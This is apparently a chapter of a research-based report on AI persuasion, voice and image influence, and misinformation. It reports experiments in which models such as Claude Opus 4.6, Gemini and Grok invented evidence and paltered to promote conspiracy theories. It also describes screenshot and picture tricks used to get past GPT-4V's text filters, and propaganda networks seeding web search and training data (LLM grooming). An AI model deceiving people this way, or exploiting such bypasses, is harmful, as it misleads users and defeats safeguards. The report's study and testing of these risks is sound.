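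People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more, an increase over three times as large. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is not, since the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts. Participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk with than the canvassers.

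The money was a small bonus of £1 that participants had just received. The experiment can't show whether Claude would do as well at getting strangers to sign up for £10 a month, the kind of commitment canvassers usually seek. The effect was also gone when the researchers offered participants another pound some months later.

### Coaching the people and slowing the machine

People who play board games against superior programs often improve, and persuaders might also improve by practising against a better AI. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and review their own earlier conversations, which were marked with how far each had shifted the other person's view. At any point in an old conversation, they could also see what the AI would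 have written in their place.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which may be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. The 4.6-point figure in the table above pools the AI's results from all three experiments on opinions.

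The other approach was to handicap the AI. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore created a slowed version that waited about 92 seconds and kept its messages short. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the data already collected, the next day's target is

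$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

For example, if the debaters' average is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 in the first half of the experiment, its new target is (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51.

When slowed to a person's pace, the AI lost 4.2 points and persuaded about as well as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world and had received a day of coaching. The estimated difference was 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The software chose at random who talked to the slowed version, so this is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on writing long messages quickly.

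### Does the number of claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue more specifically that speed and length matter because they let a model fit in more fact-checkable claims. The full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. When they compared people and models that made similar numbers of claims, the AI's lead more or less disappeared.

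Most of this evidence is correlational. There are only thirteen groups, and they differ in more than the number of claims they made. A persuader who makes many claims also writes more, knows more and probably argues better. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, but neither varied independently of other factors. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because each experimental change altered several things at once. Slowing the AI cut the number of claims it made by two-thirds, but it also made participants wait a minute and a half for each short reply. They rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned 12 points less. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, though these ratings fell by half as much.

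The contest's results allow a rough test of whether the number of claims explains persuasiveness. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling, if claims were the whole reason. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, so they must have gone from about three to between four and five. At 2.6 points per doubling, they should have gained about 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of the 1.0 they did gain. But the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, and instead they tied. Either the debaters made up the difference in some other way, or claims beyond the first few add less than the comparison between the two versions of the AI suggests.

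Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the theory. They used the same information instruction as the 2025 trials and found no overall benefit. What it did depended on the model:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August 2025) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August 2025) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
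| GPT-4.1 (August 2025) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The figures give the share of people moved to the chatbot's side, in percentage points. In August, only GPT-4.1's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, and OpenAI's next model showed the same pattern. The small gains for Claude and Grok could be noise.

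To look for the reason, Chen and colleagues compared how strongly each conversation used ten strategies with how far the person's opinion moved. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to the size of the change. Urging the person to act, for instance by signing a petition, was associated with the largest changes, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Openly arguing with the participant and hedging were both associated with smaller changes. These are also correlations, and a shift in the person's opinion could have affected which strategies the model used. The use of sources and numbers was rated only from 1 to 5, so the rating may not distinguish a conversation with 15 claims from one with 35.

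The two groups' results may differ because of the issues they studied. Chen and colleagues used two much-debated American issues, and many participants may have already heard the main facts. The British trials covered hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being told to, so asking for more mainly crowds out whatever else they do well. The contest used the information instruction for every model, including GPT-5.4. If that instruction still weakens OpenAI's models, the contest's results understate how persuasive they could be.

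Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts, which made them less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may damage a model's arguments in general. A person told to discuss the minimum wage without mentioning any facts would also sound evasive. The experiment also doesn't show that 30 facts are more persuasive than 10.

How people perceive a model also affects how persuasive it is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages. Its instructions stayed the same throughout, but it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A theory based only on the number of claims would not explain this difference.

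Sounding certain does not explain the AI's lead either. An earlier comparison of a model with paid human persuaders linked part of the model's success to its use of emphatic words. In the contest, the models used fewer such words than the people did, although they also hedged less.

The speed and length of the AI's messages very probably cause its lead over experts, and their factual content probably accounts for part of it. Whether the number of claims matters in itself is much less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations. Each claim might make the case slightly more persuasive, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a given person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while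 holding the length, speed and tone of the messages constant.

The third explanation would be the most worrying, and one result from the contest makes it harder to dismiss. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost uncorrelated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but participants could not tell which kind they were talking to.

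## What pictures and voices add

Almost all the experiments described so far used typed text. A model that can also speak, interpret photographs or produce pictures might persuade or deceive people more effectively, and many warnings are based on the assumption that it will. Research on human speakers gives some reason to expect this. In a study of American presidential campaign speeches, Damann, Knox and Lucas show that analysing only the words gives biased results unless listeners ignore the delivery or speakers never vary it with the words. To measure the effect of delivery, they changed features such as volume with audio-editing software. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Tone of Voice and Delivery Shape Presidential Campaigns*, they also hired ten voice actors because edited recordings miss some nuances of natural speech. Synthetic voices make such experiments easier and can also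 hold a conversation.

### An AI on the telephone

In May and June 2025, Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues had an AI argue about politics by telephone with about 4,300 American adults. They wanted to know why many earlier studies had found women less politically persuasive than men on average, and published their results in 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes two common explanations. One is that listeners associate some topics with men and others with women, and give less authority to a speaker who does not fit. The other is that men and women differ in word choice and *prosody*, meaning pitch, tone, loudness and pace. Even trained actors struggle to separate these in a live conversation.

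The experiment had four steps. The details of the calls come from Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report.

1. Participants answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor. The researchers combined the answers on each topic into one score.
2. The researchers grouped participants by gender and party, then randomly assigned each a topic and a male or female voice.
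3. The AI called for two to three minutes, asked for the participant's view and gave several arguments against it. One program transcribed the participant's words, GPT-4o wrote the reply, and the system read it out in one of 14 synthetic voices.
4. Participants answered the questions about spending again.

Participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI, although it did not introduce itself as one during the call.

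On average, people moved towards the side the AI argued for, and male and female voices persuaded them about equally well. With about 2,150 people per voice, the experiment was very unlikely to miss a large advantage for male voices. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/2150} \approx 0.03$ standard deviations, so the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, even without adjusting for people's first answers.

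A smaller difference may exist for particular arguments. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. Век describes the penalty as slight and says it came from an exploratory analysis that needs further testing. This caution seems right, because dividing the sample by voice, topic and side of the argument leaves eight groups of roughly 540 people, which doubles the margin of error to about 0.12.

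Participants also changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the topic probably caused the first difference, though two topics are too few to show what about defence mattered. They could not assign gender, so the second difference may come from some other difference between the women and men in the sample.

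The size of the average shift is harder to interpret. The AI argued against whatever each person already thought, so some of the shift may be ordinary drift towards the middle. This drift should be about the same for both voices and shouldn't affect the comparison between them.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a call persuades better than a typed chat, because everyone received a call. GPT-4o worked only from a transcript, so it could not respond to the person's tone or hesitation. A model that processes sound directly might use these cues to persuade people better, but the experiment did not test that.

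The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas someone who gets an unexpected call from a campaign's AI can hang up. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion does not examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

### Speech compared with text

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice, outside testers got the model to repeat false information and make up conspiracy theories aloud. Some worried that falsehoods would be more persuasive when spoken, especially if a user told the model to sound emotional. OpenAI then measured how persuasive the model was and, using thresholds it had set in advance, rated its voice as low risk and its text as medium risk.

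OpenAI tested speech and text differently, so these ratings do not show that speech persuades less than text. The text test covered selected political topics, while the voice test covered hypothetical party preferences. People may hold firmer views about parties than about single policies, which would make their party views harder for any speaker to change.

The voice results also don't show whether AI clips or AI conversations persuade better, because OpenAI compared each with a different human baseline. AI clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations. If a human clip moved listeners by 5 points and a human conversation moved them by 8, an AI clip would move them by 3.9 points and an AI conversation by 5.2. The AI conversation would then persuade better than the AI clip despite its lower percentage.

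A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI clips, both close to zero. Typed conversations had a more lasting effect in the 2025 British trials, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. The difference could equally come from speech or from the questions, since OpenAI asked about party preference and Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policies.

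An AI might lose some of its persuasive advantage when it speaks, because speech limits how much it can say. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI slowed to a human pace had no lead over coached debaters. At 150 words a minute, the two sides of a three-minute call speak about 450 words in total, whereas the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiment typed a median of 614 words on their own. Talking faster would help only until the listener could no longer follow. This prediction comes from experiments with text, however, and a pleasant voice might make up for the lost words.

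A voice may affect people's trust more than their opinions. The University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that people enjoy an assistant more when its voice sounds human, and that this enjoyment lowers their sense of the security risk and their intention to stop using it. Liao and Sundar similarly found that a conversational style made a chatbot more credible. But the Kansas result is only about feeling safe with an assistant, which is different from believing what it says.

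Cloned voices can also deceive people about who is speaking. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) reports that AI can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and that scammers already imitate people's relatives this way. A listener who recognises a daughter's voice on the phone has good reason to believe it is her, and the quality of the argument may hardly matter. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research in which cloned and similar voices increased persuasion. Busby and his colleagues used synthetic voices that were not meant to sound like anyone the participants knew, so their result doesn't show how a familiar voice would affect people.

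### What a model can find in a photograph

Image input raises different worries, because a photograph can reveal things about people who never chose to use the model. Someone could photograph a stranger in the street and ask the model for the stranger's name. OpenAI called GPT-4 with image input GPT-4V, and its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is the main early account of these risks.

OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people in pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and, as examples of less public people, employees. After training the model to refuse such requests, OpenAI found that it declined more than 98 per cent of them and that its accuracy was 0 per cent. The score of zero must come from refusals and doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise anyone. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that always guessed would be right about 20 per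 cent of the time. Anyone who found a way around the refusals might still have got a name.

The refusals also disadvantaged blind people. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired sight, built GPT-4V into an app that describes photographs. By September 2023 its 16,000 test users were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many asked for descriptions of faces, including those of relatives and people they met, because sighted people can see this for themselves. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

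Some of the app's descriptions were wrong. One tester said it had "very confidently" reported a dish that was not on the menu. A blind user cannot easily notice such a mistake, so Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

GPT-4V could often work out where someone had taken a photograph, but usually only the city. OpenAI considered it unlikely that anyone could find a person's exact location with the model alone. Knowing the city still narrows the search considerably for someone who already has the person's name or employer.

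Pictures also gave users new ways around the model's safeguards. A user could put a forbidden request in a screenshot, where a filter that checked only typed text would miss it, or replace a word with a picture, such as a knife for "kill". OpenAI trained the model on such examples and added software that reads and checks the text in images. On tricks that OpenAI already knew about, the model then refused 97.2 per cent of requests for illicit advice in one internal test, and the full system refused every request in a set of screenshots.

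The model was unreliable at judging whether an image contained false information. Testers found that its success seemed to depend on how well known and how recent a false claim was, and OpenAI advised against using it to check facts. It also made mistakes with images unrelated to disinformation. It confused left and right on medical scans, and when testers showed it the flags of several states and asked which one to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

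OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, so these results do not show the limits of current models.

### Pictures beside a claim

A multimodal model can also write text to fit a picture, and OpenAI warned that this could make disinformation more effective. It based the warning partly on experiments by Fenn and colleagues (2019), who found that people using a simulated social media feed were more likely to believe, like and share a claim when it came with a *nonprobative* photo. Such a photo is related to the claim but gives no evidence for it. For example, a claim about where a bridge's steel was made might appear beside a photo of the bridge, which doesn't show where the steel came from.

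Nonprobative photos, which illustrate a claim without being evidence for it, increase belief in true statements as well as false ones, so they do not specifically help liars. They are also easy to find online without AI. An image generator adds more for events that never happened, because no real photographs of them exist. A fabricated picture of a bridge collapsing looks like direct evidence of the collapse, and experiments with nonprobative photos do not measure how persuasive such fake evidence is. OpenAI noted that the risk depends on who spreads the picture, where it appears and whether it carries a watermark.

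### How models judge persuasive pictures

A model that could predict which pictures persuade people could produce hundreds and select the most persuasive, much as the reward model in the British trials selected typed replies. Two groups of researchers have tested models on this prediction and found that they do it badly. Both groups used a public collection that pairs pictures with short messages, such as "Make coffee at home". Four people had rated how persuasive each picture was for its message, from 0 to 10.

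Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, tested GPT-5 and three other models on 562 pairs that should have been easy, because all four human raters had scored each picture's persuasiveness either 0 to 2 or 8 to 10. The models recognised nearly all the persuasive pictures but also called many of the unpersuasive ones persuasive.

Park and Kim then looked for features that were associated with high ratings. The table gives the odds ratio of a high rating for pictures with each feature.

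| Feature of the picture | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object from the message | 3.36 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 2.03 | 2.73 |
| A person | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 2.48 |
| Readable text | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

People and models both favoured pictures that showed an object from the message, but the models went wrong by treating the object as enough on its own. When people had rated a picture low, GPT-5 was more likely to rate it high by mistake if it showed the object. People also tended to find pictures with readable text less persuasive, and none of the models clearly shared this preference.

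Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, found the same shortcut in four small open models. One model judged a picture persuasive for "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found it unpersuasive. The models scored between 50.6 and 65.2 per cent on *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's success rates on persuasive and unpersuasive pictures. Guessing would score 50 per cent. LLaVA-1.6 scored lowest. It called almost every picture persuasive, so it was right about 99.8 per cent of the persuasive pictures but only about 1 per cent of the unpersuasive ones. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before they answered made three of the four less accurate.

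A picture's effect depends on the person who sees it, so AI-generated pictures may persuade people even if models judge their persuasiveness poorly. Lee and colleagues used only AI-generated pictures, and people had rated about half of those in the final test set persuasive. These ratings show that generators can make pictures people find convincing, though not that the pictures changed anyone's mind. Instead of relying on a model, a campaign could have its staff choose the pictures, or test several on small audiences and keep the one that works best.

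The models' judgement is also fairly easy to improve. Lee and colleagues trained the four models on about 820 labelled pictures, with explanations written by larger models, and balanced accuracy rose to between 72.5 and 75.7 per cent. People agreed with 50 to 61 per cent of the models' "persuasive" verdicts before training and 73 to 77 per cent afterwards, which would be good enough to help a campaign discard many of its weaker pictures. The untrained models' errors are a problem for developers' safety testing, because a model that judges nearly every picture persuasive cannot identify the ones that deserve concern.

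## False content, deliberate and accidental

A model can produce false text because someone instructs it to mislead, because it makes a mistake, or because it repeats a falsehood from its training text or a web page it consulted. The reader may see the same sentence in each case, but the remedies differ. For instance, teaching a model to refuse dishonest requests does not stop it from giving a wrong date in an ordinary answer.

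### Instructions to mislead

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. Most earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had achieved little. But GPT-4 was both right and good at arguing, so the experiment couldn't show whether its accuracy or its skill at arguing had changed people's minds.

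In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

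| Model | Change in belief, model arguing for | Change in belief, model arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

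A model with web access rated the checkable claims supporting the theories, and the last column gives the share it rated as false. The model also rated 91 per cent of the theories themselves as false.

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against it. The standard version argued for the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the version whose safeguards the researchers had removed, so OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference. Participants in these two experiments also thought the model arguing for the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the model arguing against it.

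The 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is solid evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. It is less certain that the effect was about equally strong in both directions, because the experiments had no control group. The researchers relied instead on earlier work in which people who chatted about something else hardly changed their ratings. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the model's real effect was 15.6 points when it argued for the theory and 10.1 when it argued against.

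Although the average shifts in belief were equal, large shifts were more common towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. Arguments for the theory mostly persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it led some to give it up almost entirely.

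### Accurate information and refusals

In the third experiment, GPT-4o had to use accurate and truthful arguments whichever side it was on. This cut its success in promoting theories by roughly two-thirds and left its success against them about the same. In 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the drop in its success. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's.

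A model can mislead people without saying much that is false. It can select suggestive facts and leave out the context, a technique known as *paltering*. To support the idea that aircraft trails control people's behaviour, for example, it might point out that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, which is true. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss most paltering.

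GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, was told to promote conspiracy theories and had the same permission to invent evidence as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it followed the instruction in only 21 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the result covers only one version and one set of prompts. Such resistance offers less protection against someone who can retrain a model, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

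### Corrections and sharing

The researchers told everyone who had talked with a model promoting a conspiracy theory that it might have misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief in a theory about chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

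This is encouraging, but people deceived outside an experiment rarely get such a correction. Participants learned within minutes that they had been deceived, and the correction addressed the specific falsehoods each had read. The experiments don't show how well a general fact check would work a week later.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had a much smaller effect. Claude and Grok raised the proportion willing to post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, both just short of statistical significance, and Gemini's smaller increase could easily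 be due to chance.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs might spread from person to person more slowly than the changes in private belief imply. But the participants only said what they would post, and a propagandist with automated accounts can post false content without their help.

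### Why models make confident mistakes

Most people don't ask a chatbot to lie, but it can still give them false answers. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a village councillor whom the training text mentions once, without a date. That text contains thousands of sentences in which a date follows "was born on", so the model gives nearly all the probability to dates. If it spreads that probability evenly over the year, each day gets about 0.3 per cent. The software then picks a date at random, and it is almost certainly wrong.

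A model's guess at a councillor's birthday reads exactly like its statement of Einstein's, which appears in many training sources. The model assigns probabilities to possible dates, and these reflect its uncertainty, but the reader sees only the date it produces. The training text contains few examples of admitting this kind of ignorance, because people who don't know a councillor's birthday seldom write that they don't.

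Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but it can also reward guessing. Many tests give one mark for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects $p$ marks from a guess and 0 from declining, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs $k$ marks, a guess is worth making only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

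With a penalty of 3 marks for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Such a penalty will reduce errors, but the model will also decline more questions that it could have answered correctly, which may irritate users.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that the leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18 per cent of tests in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). The share of responses that were neither refusals nor falsehoods therefore also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent.

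Fewer refusals probably explain about half of the increase in falsehoods. In 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 26 per cent of the questions they answered (18 of every 69). If the questions they declined were no harder than the others, answering everything would have raised the share of all questions answered with the false claim from 18 to 26 per cent. Web search is a good candidate to explain the remaining 9 points. Chatbots had gained it by 2025, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) lists it with fewer refusals as a change that made them more useful but also more likely to spread falsehoods.

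### Measured error rates on the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One question was whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. DW (2025) reports that journalists graded about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

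The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the four assistants' answers. That figure can include true answers that credit the wrong newspaper, although headlines often present it as the share of false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, while 20 per cent of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information (EBU, 2025). Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 per cent.

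ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports some improvement, with the figure falling from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC study to 37 per cent in this one. The 37 per cent is lower than the overall 45 per cent, probably because it covers only the part of the new study that is comparable with the old one.

No test of 2026 repeats this design on the same scale. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 per cent for January, lower than in August 2025, based on 11 chatbots and ten false claims. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its testers play an innocent user, a user whose question assumes the falsehood, and one who wants help spreading it. The average therefore combines accidental errors and compliance with bad requests, so it isn't the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

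Another 2026 study, by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, examined the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. About one in nine of the summaries' factual claims had no support in the sources they cited. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations, so here too the rate of fabrication was much lower than the headline figure.

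Counting false statements can also understate the problem. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so make conspiracy theories seem more respectable. Unlike GPT-4o when it paltered, these chatbots had not been instructed to mislead.

Some errors remain even under favourable conditions. In the third conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o had strict instructions to be accurate, and when it argued against the theories it was nearly always on the right side. Even so, 4.0 per cent of its claims against them were false. At about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is about one false claim in every two conversations.

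### Propaganda in search results

A chatbot with web search retrieves pages and adds them to its prompt before it answers, so it can repeat false stories published after its training ended. Propagandists may try to exploit this by publishing pages meant for chatbots, a tactic called *LLM grooming* (LLM stands for large language model).

The main suspected source of deliberate false content is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. By NewsGuard's count, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, spreading just 207 false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) relayed NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was meant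 to influence AI models rather than human readers.

A test the following month, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, produced a much lower figure. Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a falsehood.

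Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions, such as detailed ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers found little evidence of successful grooming and concluded that chatbots cite Pravda because of *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions without publishing the full set, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

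That is a good reason not to treat 33 per cent as a general rate, but the two explanations are compatible. Someone who wanted to groom a chatbot that searches the web would publish on subjects nobody else covers, and the researchers accept that someone may create a data void on purpose. The 5 per cent figure isn't a general rate either, because ten of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report or closely matched Pravda stories, and repeating the questions produced more answers but covered no new subjects.

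Newer chatbots did fairly well in a test by the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July, the testers took 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots about each one neutrally, then again as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The testers asked several of the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, and all of those rejected the premise.

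NPR then compared chatbots with search engines by a lenient standard. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed only if its answer never challenged the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time, while Google's usually succeeded. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. That limits what the result shows about everyday use, but it doesn't affect the comparison, since every tool received the same questions.

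Chatbots can repeat planted stories. When asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Copilot gave a false figure and cited AmigoNews.net. NewsGuard reports that this site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. The choice of chatbot also matters. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) describes a NewsGuard test in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time.

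### Propaganda in the training text

A company can block a bad website from its chatbot's searches within minutes, but text that a model has already trained on is harder to remove. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 came from one monthly collection of 2 billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000.

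DFRLab also gave the version of Llama 3.1 405B without post-training the first sentence of an article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine by RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The model completed the article almost word for word. It must have trained on the text, but that doesn't mean a finished chatbot would present the story as true. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian propaganda site, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive also accidentally missed the text of several Chinese propaganda sites because its software could not read text loaded the way those sites loaded it.

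Ordinary state media may matter more than sites aimed at chatbots. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 3.1 million documents in a public Chinese-language training collection contained passages closely matching Chinese state-coordinated news. That is 1.64 per cent of the collection, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was almost 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the collection.

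The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by training a small open model further on it. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this result. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the answers to the Chinese and English versions about equally often.

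The small model provides causal evidence. The commercial comparison shows a difference that real users could encounter, but only the companies know how their models' training text produced it. These results concern favourable slant, which can occur without any false statements.

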